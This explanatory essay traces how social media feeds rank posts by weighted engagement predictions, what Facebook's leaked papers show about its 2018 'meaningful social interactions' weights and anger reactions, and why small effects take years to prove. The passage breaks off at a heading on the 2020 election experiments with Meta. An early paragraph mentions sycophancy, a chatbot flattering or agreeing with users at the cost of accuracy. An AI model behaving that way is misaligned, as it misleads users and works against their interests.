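# Social media ranking algorithms as a precedent for delayed, contested evidence of harm

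## How feeds rank posts and why late evidence weakens accountability

A social media ranking algorithm is the software that decides which posts a user sees and in what order. In the early years of Facebook and Twitter, users mostly saw posts from accounts they followed, roughly newest first. Between about 2009 and 2016, the large companies moved to engagement-optimized feeds, which order posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning measurable activity such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) dates the change at Instagram and Twitter to 2016 and at Reddit to 2021. The paper came out of a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms and is one of the few public accounts by people who have run these systems.

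Outsiders then needed about ten years to collect enough evidence to dispute the companies' account of how the feeds affected users. Researchers still disagree about two of the biggest questions, the effects on political polarization and on adolescent mental health.

The delay matters beyond social media because AI developers now make related decisions. A chatbot's expressed values are the priorities and judgements that show in its answers, such as how far it flatters, refuses, takes sides or defers. They depend partly on choices developers make in training. A familiar example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If the effects of such choices on people are small and slow, the public may wait similarly long for evidence of them. How good the comparison is depends on what the feed companies were choosing and why the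 results took so long to arrive.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Social media platforms use nearly the same overall design to rank posts, though the details differ. *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose* (Massachi, 2022) describes one sequence for all the large platforms: gather posts, collect data about them, predict what the user will do, combine the predictions into a score, and sort the posts by score. The documentation that X, formerly Twitter, published for its "For You" feed (X, 2026) is a convenient example.

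X first gathers candidates. It takes recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches everyone else's posts for ones that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked. No company can score every post for every visit, so this rough, fast selection cuts the pool to a few hundred, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in a guide for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University.

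A machine-learning model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability of each action the user might take. X predicts fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, "dwell" (pausing on a post while scrolling), muting, blocking and reporting. The estimates are based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Predictions for any single post are poor. Narayanan puts the share of recommended posts that users engage with below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are useful in aggregate, over millions of people.

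Next comes the arithmetic. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(u,p) = \sum_{a} w_a \cdot P(a \mid u,p)$$

Here *u* is the user, *p* is the post, *a* ranges over the possible actions, and *w* is the weight given to each action. X gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting, so a post ranks lower if people are likely to report it. TikTok's formula, which *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reproduces from a leaked document, has the same form and includes expected play time as a term.

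Last, the system adjusts the scores and sorts the posts. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author so that one person doesn't fill the screen, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and shows the top posts after a final check for spam and violent material. In practice, ranking functions often have hundreds more terms, according to Cunningham and colleagues, including scores for a post's quality that don't depend on the viewer. But the weighted sum is the core of the ranking and involves the most consequential choice.

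### Why the weights are a choice of values

In an invented example, a holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while a post sneering at a politician has a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. With a weight of 1 on both actions, the photo scores 0.11 and the sneer 0.05. If the weight on replies rises to 15, the photo scores 0.25 and the sneer 0.33. The sneer now ranks first, although neither the user nor the posts have changed.

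Data can show how likely a reply is, but not whether a reply should have a weight of 1 or 15. Milli and colleagues write that employees usually set the weights using surveys, their own judgement, and trials of different versions on random groups of users. A company could pick the weights that keep the most users coming back, but keeping users would still be an aim the company had chosen. Cunningham and colleagues also report that finding those weights is a hard statistical problem with no agreed method.

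The same holds for a kinder aim. Milli and colleagues work out the best weights for a platform that wants to show people what they would value on reflection. If the makers of posts do not try to game the system, the best weight on an action is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{how much likelier users are to take the action on a better post}}{\text{the variance of the prediction}}$$

so a like, which people tend to keep for things they value, deserves more weight than a click, unless likes are so rare that the model predicts them badly. It is a neat result. But the top line of the fraction needs a number for which posts are "better", and somebody has to say what that means.

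Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that ranking by engagement favours short-term, individual values such as enjoyment and novelty, although companies have often described engagement as a neutral measure of what people want. They had a language model label the posts in people's own Twitter feeds using a standard psychological list of 19 basic values, let the participants set how much each value should count, and re-ranked the feeds to match. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to the old one (an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation). This shows that engagement is a poor stand-in for what people say they value, but not that people would be happier with the re-ranked feed, since the experiments tested whether participants could recognise it.

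In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a related team (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 X users to find which way the mismatch runs. Posts that clashed with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the "For You" feed than posts that fitted them, with the feed of followed accounts as the comparison. Stanford HAI summarises the result in *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The proposed explanation is that people engage with posts they disagree with, and an angry reply raises a post's score just as a friendly one does. A defender of engagement ranking could argue, with some justification, that clicks show what people want more accurately than questionnaires do, but that is a claim about which of a person's preferences ought to count, and so a claim about values.

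The usual point of comparison for a ranked feed is the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, with no predictions or weights. It has its own bias, since it gives the most space to whoever posts most. Twitter kept a group of users on such a feed from 2016 onwards, and the rate of "marginally abusive" posts they saw was about 8% higher than for other users. They also saw roughly 38% fewer posts a day, which largely explains why companies prefer ranking. The two feeds differ both in which posts appear and in their order, so a researcher who compares them is testing both differences at once.

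### Accountability by results

Users never voted on the weights that rank their feeds, and the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input and output legitimacy helps in asking what entitles a company to set them. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, draws the distinction from Lincoln's phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people". Under input legitimacy, people should accept a decision because it came from their own preferences, expressed through elections and public debate, while under output legitimacy they should accept it because it serves their common interest and solves problems they could not solve alone. Scharpf (1999), in *Governing in Europe*, takes up the worry that European integration was weakening national governments' capacity to solve problems, and their legitimacy with it. In Scharpf (2003), *Problem-Solving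 Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, good performance on one kind of legitimacy does not fully make up for a deficit on the other.

Scharpf was writing about states, which can tax and jail people. Platforms can't, and users may leave, so applying his idea to companies is a stretch. Still, signing up isn't enough consent to a feed, because few users touch the controls they have. On most platforms the share is a few percent at most, according to Cunningham and colleagues. People who never sign up also live among neighbours and fellow voters who did. Scharpf also holds that the need for justification grows with the interests at stake, so a feed of cat videos needs less of it than a feed that might sway an election. With so little input from users, companies' accountability has to rest on results, meaning whether the product is good for people.

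Accountability works only if the outcome is visible while someone can still change course and can be traced to the decision that caused it. Scharpf doesn't pair these conditions, but the second is close to a point in his 1998 paper, that voters rightly blame governments for failures because they assume the state has the means to prevent them. Where governments lose control over results, that blame is no longer justified.

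Narayanan argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute guide that companies optimize feeds for engagement because they can measure it within seconds, while nobody has a good way to connect a decision about one post to its long-term effect. Feeds therefore rank posts using a signal that arrives early, while the effects that matter to the public appear late or are hard to separate from everything else that happens to people.

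Early results can even be the opposite of later ones. Facebook kept a random group of users on a version of its ranking with fewer quality terms. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Facebook tracks user activity closely, but companies typically base launch decisions on experiments that last a week or two.

Outsiders can publicly dispute a company's claims about its product's effects once they have enough evidence. Until then, the company is judging its own claims, whether or not they are right. Outsiders can get evidence from leaks, data that the law requires the company to share, their own experiments, or discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents.

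Publishing a platform's ranking code is not enough to show whether its feed harms users. In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to release its engagement formula, but the numbers in the formula were not in the code because staff change them so often, as Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* When X released new code in early 2026, it withheld the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X added a small trained model that May, so outsiders can now run the pipeline. Doing so would show them how it sorts posts, but not how a year of that sorting affects people.

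### Why small effects are slow to prove

To find that out, researchers compare people. In a field experiment, they randomly assign users to different conditions, such as a ranked or a chronological feed, while those users use the product as usual. In a natural experiment, they rely on an event outside their control instead of random assignment, such as a launch that reached some places before others. The outcome might be a well-being score or affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing political side. Affective polarization is often measured as the gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. To compare effects on different outcomes, researchers state them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people already differ on the outcome. If the SD of the party gap is 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD.

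People differ from one another far more than a feed changes any of them, so two groups will differ a little by the luck of the draw. With *n* people in each, the typical size of that luck (the standard error) is √(2/*n*) SD. By convention researchers accept an effect when luck alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time, which takes 1.96 standard errors. They also want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, called 80% power, which takes another 0.84. A true effect of *d* SD must therefore equal about 2.8 standard errors:

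$$d = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, urged statisticians who plan drug trials to memorise this rule. It slightly overestimates the sample needed. For an effect of 0.2 SD, the rule gives 400 people per group, while Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give 393. Because *d* is squared, an effect half as big needs four times as many people.

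| True effect (SD) | People needed in each group | Chance of detecting it with 1,000 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 99% |
| 0.12 | about 1,100 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 20% |
| 0.03 | about 17,800 | 10% |

The bottom rows are the relevant ones. Cunningham and colleagues find that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. A university team that recruits 2,000 people to look for an effect of 0.03 SD will get a null result nine times in ten, which means only that it could not tell the effect apart from zero. The tenth time, the estimate must be at least 0.088 SD to pass the 5% test, nearly three times the true effect. A decade of such studies would yield many nulls and a few alarming findings, all from the same small effect, and both sides of the debate could cite evidence in good faith.

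Measuring participants before the experiment reduces the number needed, because researchers can subtract much of the variation that already existed between them. If the earlier score correlates at 0.7 with the later one, the required number falls by about half, from 17,800 to roughly 9,100 per group. Dropouts raise that number, and so do participants who ignore their assigned feed. If half of all participants ignore it, the measured effect halves and the required number quadruples.

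An effect of 0.03 SD is probably too small to matter much to one person. If we compared a random affected person with a random unaffected one, the affected person would be worse off about 50.8% of the time. But if an outcome follows a bell curve and a billion users all shift by 0.03 SD, about 1.7 million more people end up at least two SDs worse than the original average, where serious trouble might be expected to start. The average may also hide a shift of 0.3 SD in a tenth of users and none in the rest. Researchers could detect that with fewer than 200 people per group if they knew which tenth to study, but they usually don't. If they test twenty subgroups to find out, they should expect about one false alarm.

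Companies can run very large studies. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those who had a new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months. But such a study compares individuals who all live in the same changed environment. A system-wide effect appears only when a whole population uses a product, so an experiment on separate individuals cannot detect it. In a model by Milli and colleagues, competing producers put more effort into provoking an action the higher its weight and the easier it is to provoke, which is one way a system-wide effect could arise. Suppose a platform raises the weight on replies and publishers turn combative in response. If researchers then move half their participants to a chronological feed, both halves still follow the same combative publishers, and the comparison misses the weight's effect on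 publishers. However, critics who answer every null result by pointing to system-wide effects are making a claim that no such experiment could refute.

To catch these effects, researchers would have to randomize whole communities, which takes a much larger sample because people in one community resemble each other and each extra person adds less information. Naqvi and colleagues give the standard correction, which multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of people per community and ICC is the share of all variation that lies between communities. With 1,000 people per town and an ICC of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 11, and detecting an effect of 0.03 SD requires about 195 towns in each group. Few researchers will ever get to run such a trial. A staggered launch sometimes provides a rough version of one, but only until every place has the product, because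 then no comparison group remains.

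## Facebook's ranking formula, from early warnings to the 2021 leak

Facebook had enough users to run large experiments that outsiders could not, and leaks have since exposed much of what its staff learned. Its feed is probably the best-documented case of a company's public claims and its private findings from the same period.

### The ranked feed and the filter bubble

Facebook launched its News Feed, the stream of posts that users see when they open the site, in September 2006. It added the like button in February 2009, and later that year it made a feed sorted partly by popularity the default. Company engineers described the formula, then called EdgeRank, at a developers' conference in April 2010. An "edge" was any action on a post, such as a comment, a like or a tag, and a post's score was a sum over its edges:

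$$\text{score} = \sum_{e} u_e \, w_e \, d_e$$

Here *u* is the closeness between the viewer and the person who took the action, *w* is a weight for the type of action, and *d* is a factor that shrinks as the action ages. Facebook did not publish the weights. Machine-learning predictions later replaced most of this calculation, but closeness and undisclosed weights were central again in 2018.

The first influential criticism came from Eli Pariser, an activist who had run the progressive campaign group MoveOn. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he wrote that links from conservative friends had vanished from his Facebook feed because he clicked more often on links from liberal friends. A filter bubble is the private selection of information that personalizing software builds around each user. The software infers a person's tastes from clicks, shows more of the same, and treats the next clicks as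 confirmation. Pariser argued that, unlike people who choose a partisan news channel and know its slant, people in a filter bubble do not choose what is left out and cannot see what is missing. As a result, he argued, citizens gradually lose the shared facts they need to argue with one another.

Pariser's evidence for filter bubbles was mostly anecdotal. He thought people would see too little of the other side, while Facebook's employees later worried that the feed showed people the other side at its most infuriating. Research on X's "For You" feed fits the employees' worry better, because it found that posts that clashed with users' values were more likely to appear.

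### Two studies by Facebook's own researchers

In June 2014, Adam Kramer, a Facebook data scientist, and two academic co-authors published the first well-known experiment on the feed. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported a test on 689,003 people over one week in January 2012. Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. Facebook withheld some of friends' positive posts from one group and some of their negative posts from another. Each post of the targeted kind had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out each time the user loaded the feed. Control groups had a similar share of posts withheld at random.

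People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts that week, by about one word in a thousand, and slightly more negative words. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations. By the 16/*d*² rule, a study needs about 40,000 people per group to detect an effect that small, and Facebook had roughly 155,000 per group. Kramer and his co-authors argued that tiny effects still matter at Facebook's size because they could add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That is true of the words people posted, but it is much less clear whether anyone's mood changed, because people may match the tone of a conversation without feeling any different.

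Most of the outcry concerned consent. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as informed consent, though nobody had told them about the test. Cornell University, where the co-authors had worked, did not give the experiment a full ethics review, on the grounds that Facebook had run it for its own purposes. The journal, *PNAS*, published an expression of concern, and Kramer apologized for the anxiety the paper had caused. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several colleagues defended the study in *Nature*. They argued that Facebook constantly altered feeds without measuring the emotional effects, and that punishing the one team that had measured them and published the results would drive such research into secrecy. Both sides had a point, since users had no say in either the test or the untested changes.

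Facebook's researchers took up the filter bubble directly in 2015. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, published in *Science*, Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic followed 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. They classified news links by the politics of the people who shared them and called a link "cross-cutting" if it came mainly from the other side. Then they measured how much cross-cutting news dropped out at each step on the way to the reader:

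| Step | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share if people got news from random users | about 45% | about 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of what their friends posted | 24% | 35% |
| Further reduction due to ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Further reduction due to users' choice of what to click | 6% | 17% |

The last two rows show relative differences. For example, ranking made liberals about 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting story than one that matched their politics. The researchers concluded that users' own choices limited exposure more than the algorithm did. Their numbers support this for conservatives but not for liberals, and for both groups the choice of friends affected exposure at least as much as ranking did.

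The sample drew the sharpest criticism. Only about 9% of American users declared their politics in a usable form, and only about 4% also logged in regularly enough to be included. The sociologist Eszter Hargittai objected that readers had to look in the supplementary material to learn this. People who declare their politics on a profile may well click differently from people who don't, and the ranking model learns from clicks. The media scholar Christian Sandvig disputed the comparison between the ranking's effect and users' own choices, because users can only choose among the posts the ranking shows them. Outsiders could not draw a better sample to settle the matter because Facebook held the data.

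### Why Facebook changed the formula in 2018

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell throughout 2017, and "original broadcast" posts, in which people write about their own lives, continued a years-long decline. Facebook did not discuss the problem in public. The fullest account is *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on leaked documents. Employees feared that people would eventually stop using the site. They suspected that professionally made video was crowding out friends' posts, but one data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined".

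Facebook did not seriously consider abandoning ranking, even after it earned more from advertising in a test that nearly switched ranking off. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes the test, which a Facebook researcher ran on 0.05% of users in February 2018. Those users scrolled past more posts. The researcher guessed that they were scrolling in frustration and so saw more adverts, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, part of Gizmodo's project to publish the leaked papers. In a presentation that May titled "Is Ranking Good?", an employee wrote that usage drops at once wherever ranking is off. The same employee worried that ranking lets people add friends they don't care about with no downside, which discourages personal posts and helps bad posts spread. Colleagues disagreed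 in the comments, according to the same writers' *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

In November 2017 the News Feed team adopted a new goal, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, and had little more than a month to decide how much weight to give each kind of interaction. The CNN reporter Metz describes the process in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about how. Staff also studied experiments that had given some posts a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts the recipients would write. The weights were therefore based partly on what people said they valued and partly on what led them to post more.

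Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society noticed that the document does not mention asking anyone about the content of the posts or comments. A long insult could therefore earn as many points as a long message of sympathy.

Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018. *Facebook Friends?* (2018), a report from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, attributes it to extreme public pressure after the discovery that Russian government entities had used the News Feed to spread discord before the 2016 American election. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research showing that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with other people. He presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected time on the site and some measures of engagement to fall. He did not mention that commenting was already falling or that the change was meant to reverse the decline.

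The two motives can coexist. In a training video, an employee spoke of an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would leave an app that was bad for them. Tests in August 2018 showed that MSI had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Reports conflict on whether Facebook sacrificed time spent on the platform. Hagey and Horwitz write that this time fell, but a November 2019 staff note quoted by Metz lists the time users spent looking at their News Feeds among the measures that rose.

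### The points, and how they reorder two posts

MSI was a point system. These were its values for the first half of 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad, angry) | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15, according to Metz; 30, according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

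Roughly, a comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, with 0.5 for people who only belonged to the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The disagreement over RSVPs may come from different versions of the scale. Metz took the lower figure from a December 2017 staff note that labelled it the final weight.

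Facebook set the value of a reaction at five points in 2017, before MSI, while telling the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes", according to Merrill and Oremus (2021) in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a *Washington Post* article. Love and sadness earned five points too, as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out, but many readers took the *Post* headline to mean that Facebook had singled out anger.

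Facebook then changed the weights in three steps. In 2018 it lowered every reaction to four points. Techdirt reports that this cut applied only to anger, but Metz cites an employee's note from December 2019 confirming that all reactions still had equal weight then. In 2020 the company lowered them all to 1.5, then set anger to zero and raised love and sadness to two. Merrill and Oremus date this last step to September 2020, and a staff post of 15 September forecast it for about 1 October.

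Two invented posts show what such numbers do. Suppose that out of every thousand people who see a photo of a new puppy, 120 like it, 10 react with love, 2 write a significant comment and 1 reshares it without text. Out of every thousand who see a post accusing a local politician of corruption, 20 like it, 40 react with anger, 3 write a significant comment and 4 reshare it. All of them are friends of the person who posted, so no discount applies. With the weights of early 2018:

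$$\text{puppy} = 120(1) + 10(5) + 2(30) + 1(5) = 235$$

$$\text{accusation} = 20(1) + 40(5) + 3(30) + 4(5) = 330$$

The puppy post got twice as many responses but scores lower. The next table repeats the calculation for each later set of reaction weights, keeping the weights for comments and reshares at their early 2018 values.

| Reaction weights | Puppy | Accusation | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
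| Every action of any kind counts 1 | 133 | 67 | Puppy |
| Early 2018: all reactions 5 | 235 | 330 | Accusation |
| Later in 2018: all reactions 4 | 225 | 290 | Accusation |
| During 2020: all reactions 1.5 | 200 | 190 | Puppy |
| From about October 2020: angry 0, love 2 | 205 | 130 | Puppy |

The real system used predicted actions and many other terms, but this simplified version still helps show which weight mattered most. If the accusation draws six significant comments instead of three, it scores 220 and beats the puppy again, even with the angry reaction weighted at zero. People angry enough to tap an emoji are often angry enough to argue in the comments, and at 30 points each, those comments add far more to the score than the emoji does. The attention paid to the angry reaction has probably distracted people from the more important weight on comments.

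If only strangers had reacted to the accusation, by contrast, the discount for strangers would lower its early 2018 score from 330 to 99, far below the puppy's. Facebook built its preference for friends and family into the formula, but the preference does little when a friend reshares the accusation and the quarrel breaks out among people who know each other.

Angry reactions were a small share of the total. According to a 2020 document that Merrill and Oremus cite, users left 429 million of them a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three sources. But Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic posts, low-quality news and anti-vaccine material, where a boost does the most damage.

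### Warnings, and what happened to the fixes

Facebook's staff had warned of problems before MSI existed. In a 2016 presentation, the company sociologist Monica Lee reported that more than a third of large German political groups on the platform contained extremist content, and that Facebook's own recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups. In a 2018 presentation, employees warned senior executives that the algorithms exploited "the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) described both presentations in the *Wall Street Journal* more than a year before the main leak.

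The same article describes an early fix called "Sparing Sharing". Facebook's formula gave someone who interacted with 1,500 posts far more influence than someone who interacted with 15, and the hyperactive accounts were much more partisan than average. In 2017 Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the News Feed's integrity team (the staff who worked against spam, false news and abuse), proposed limiting the spread of posts that these accounts disproportionately favoured. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, objected that this would punish publishers with enthusiastic followings. Zuckerberg approved the change with its weighting cut by 80%. Kaplan also worried more broadly that such fixes would fall mostly on conservative users, and that making conversations more civil was "paternalistic". The paternalism objection deserves consideration because there is no neutral way to decide which posts are too divisive,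 although the existing formula had not been chosen neutrally either.

A Facebook employee, playing devil's advocate, asked in advance whether counting reactions five times as much as likes would fill the feed with controversial posts (Nieman Lab, 2021). A colleague replied that it was possible.

After the 2018 launch, people who made posts complained about the new ranking. That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook executive to say that it rewarded divisive material and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic, so Peretti had a stake in the ranking. A Facebook researcher checked, and found in November 2018 that links to BuzzFeed with more negative comments got more clicks. The pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and sites. In the memo, the researcher compared such content to fast food,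 which doesn't keep customers forever.

In April 2019 another team returned from Europe with complaints from political parties. One Polish party's social media managers estimated that their posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm. Spanish parties said they were trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning.

Staff proposed several remedies, with different outcomes, including one aimed at long chains of reshares. Under what employees called "downstream MSI", a post ranked higher in a person's feed if the model predicted that people further down the chain, possibly strangers, would comment on it or reshare it. Removing this boost from political and health posts reduced false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked to extend it to other material. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg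 was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

Facebook took longer to cut the weight of the angry reaction. Proposals to count some reactions less, or not at all, circulated from July 2019. Late that year, at the last minute, the company dropped a plan to apply different weights worldwide. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution won out", meaning caution about treating emotions differently. Some employees had argued that anger is a core human emotion and may be essential to protest against corrupt regimes. When Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence. Users' activity did not change, so this cut did not involve the trade-off that had delayed it for more than a year.

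Public relations was a factor even in that decision. In a July 2020 document, the team weighed zero against 0.5 after discussing with the communications department which was more "externally defendable". Fear of political attack blocked other changes. Facebook had publicly denied withholding any News Feed change because of its effect on a political party. But Cameron and colleagues found an internal post from August 2019 in which an employee wrote that the company had dropped an update favouring high-quality news to avoid charges of bias against conservatives.

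Some fixes failed for more mundane reasons. Facebook often demoted a bad post by halving its score. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Those posts stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

### The Haugen disclosure and Facebook's reply

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as lead product manager for civic misinformation. Before leaving in May 2021, she secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. One alleged that Facebook had misled investors by saying that it prioritized meaningful interactions when its own studies showed that its ranking formula spread divisive, low-quality content, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. The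 *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on the documents in September 2021. Haugen identified herself as the source in a television interview on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

Much of the hearing concerned Facebook's research on teenage girls who used Instagram, but Senator John Thune asked about the 2018 change. Thune was promoting the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a bill that borrowed Pariser's ten-year-old phrase and would let users switch off personalized ranking. Haugen answered that posts provoking an extreme reaction are more likely to get a click, comment or reshare, and that Facebook's staff knew it. In the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), she also says that Facebook shows people a friend's post partly so that their likes will encourage the friend to post again.

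Haugen (2021), in *Statement of Frances Haugen*, argues that scientists could test tobacco companies' claim that filters made smoking safer, but nobody outside Facebook could test its claims about its feed. She asked Congress for full access to data for research that the company did not direct. A group of 17 news organizations then received redacted copies of the papers. Gizmodo began publishing some of the documents in April 2022, more than four years after the change to the formula. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, indexes the collection of more than 1,300 documents.

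Facebook disputed the story. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", because the feed had always counted likes, comments and shares. She said that a significant amount of research lay behind it and that the company had run three tests on subsets of users before the launch. Another spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said it was meant to promote conversations between family and friends. Nick Clegg, the vice president for global affairs, accused the *Journal* of cherry-picking quotations. Clegg (2021) adds in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that a company that rejects a researcher's idea because its costs are too high is not necessarily ignoring the research. Zuckerberg called it illogical to think that Facebook promoted anger for profit, since advertisers don't want to appear beside it.

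Parts of this defense hold up. The survey of 69,000 people and the discount for strangers are hard to explain if the focus on friends and family was only a pretext, and Clegg is right that rejecting a proposal does not prove bad faith. The argument about testing is weaker, because publishers and parties had no reason to change their posts until the new ranking reached everyone. Even a careful test on a subset of users would therefore have missed the system-wide harm that Peretti and the Polish parties described.

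On polarization, the company argued that American divisions began growing decades before Facebook existed and that polarization had fallen in some countries where Facebook use rose. These are fair points against the claim that Facebook is the main cause, but they don't address the narrower claim that a particular formula made political speech nastier. Facebook's leaders also left out some of the evidence they had. BuzzFeed News obtained a staff "playbook" for rebutting the claim that Facebook divides people, and found that it cited academic studies but no recent data from the company's own research teams. Chris Cox, the product chief who had championed the company's anti-polarization work in 2017 and 2018, co-wrote the playbook.

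### What the documents prove

The leaked papers are strong evidence of what Facebook knew and chose to do. They show that staff suspected early on that the reaction weights were a problem, and that data scientists had confirmed the link between angry reactions and bad content by 2019. Executives heard proposals to fix the problem and sometimes refused them to protect engagement or avoid political trouble. Facebook has objected to how reporters interpreted the papers and which passages they quoted, but it has largely treated the papers as genuine. Its public statements left out things its staff knew, such as the size of the reaction weight.

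Even the leaked documents require some caution, because Haugen chose which ones to copy, reporters chose which to quote, and an employee's memo is one employee's opinion. The documents also contain points in the company's favour. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful.

The documents are much weaker evidence of effects on society. The 64% figure for extremist groups is a share of joins, and it does not show how many of those people would have found such a group anyway. The *Journal* cites a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count starts just after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers under any formula.

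Poland provides the best check because someone outside the company analysed the posts. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, studied the parties' official pages for the *Washington Post*, in an article that Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted. After 2018, negative messages were more likely to be widely shared, whereas earlier a mix of positive and negative posts had done well. That supports the parties' complaint about incentives, but their own posts fit it less well. The opposition party Civic Platform had turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections and well before the ranking change, and the governing party's main page became more positive after 2018. Batorski could not see the many unofficial pages where the parties did much of their fighting.

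Evidence from the United States is similarly suggestive. Kevin Reuning and colleagues found that in the first half of 2019, local Republican parties' posts were shared about twice as often in total as those of local Democratic parties, although the Democrats posted more. They thought the 2018 ranking change might be the cause but said they could not confirm this without access to the algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

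Researchers have since found better ways to study the ranking from outside the company. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) covers Facebook's later retreat from news. It compares user reactions to news posts with reactions to posts by restaurant and shop chains, sports leagues and entertainment companies, which a change aimed at news should not affect. A fall in reactions to news alone suggests that the ranking was the cause, not a general drop in activity. The method still estimates what people saw from how they reacted, because outsiders cannot see how many people a post reached. When another analysis found that the 14 most popular posts by Polish parties in one week of 2020 all came from the far-right Confederation, Lever objected that engagement does not show what people actually see. She was right, but the company had not published reach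 figures.

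## The 2020 election experiments run with Meta

Outsiders could not see what Facebook showed its users, but in 2020 the company let a small group of academics study it. That August, Facebook (2020) announced that its own researchers would work with the academics to study how Facebook and Instagram, which it also owned, affected the American presidential election. It promised not to restrict the academics' questions or conclusions. The team ran field experiments on real feeds, several with about 20,000 people each, which no university could have done alone. The company renamed itself Meta in 2021, before any results came out.

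### Who chose the questions, held the data and had the last word

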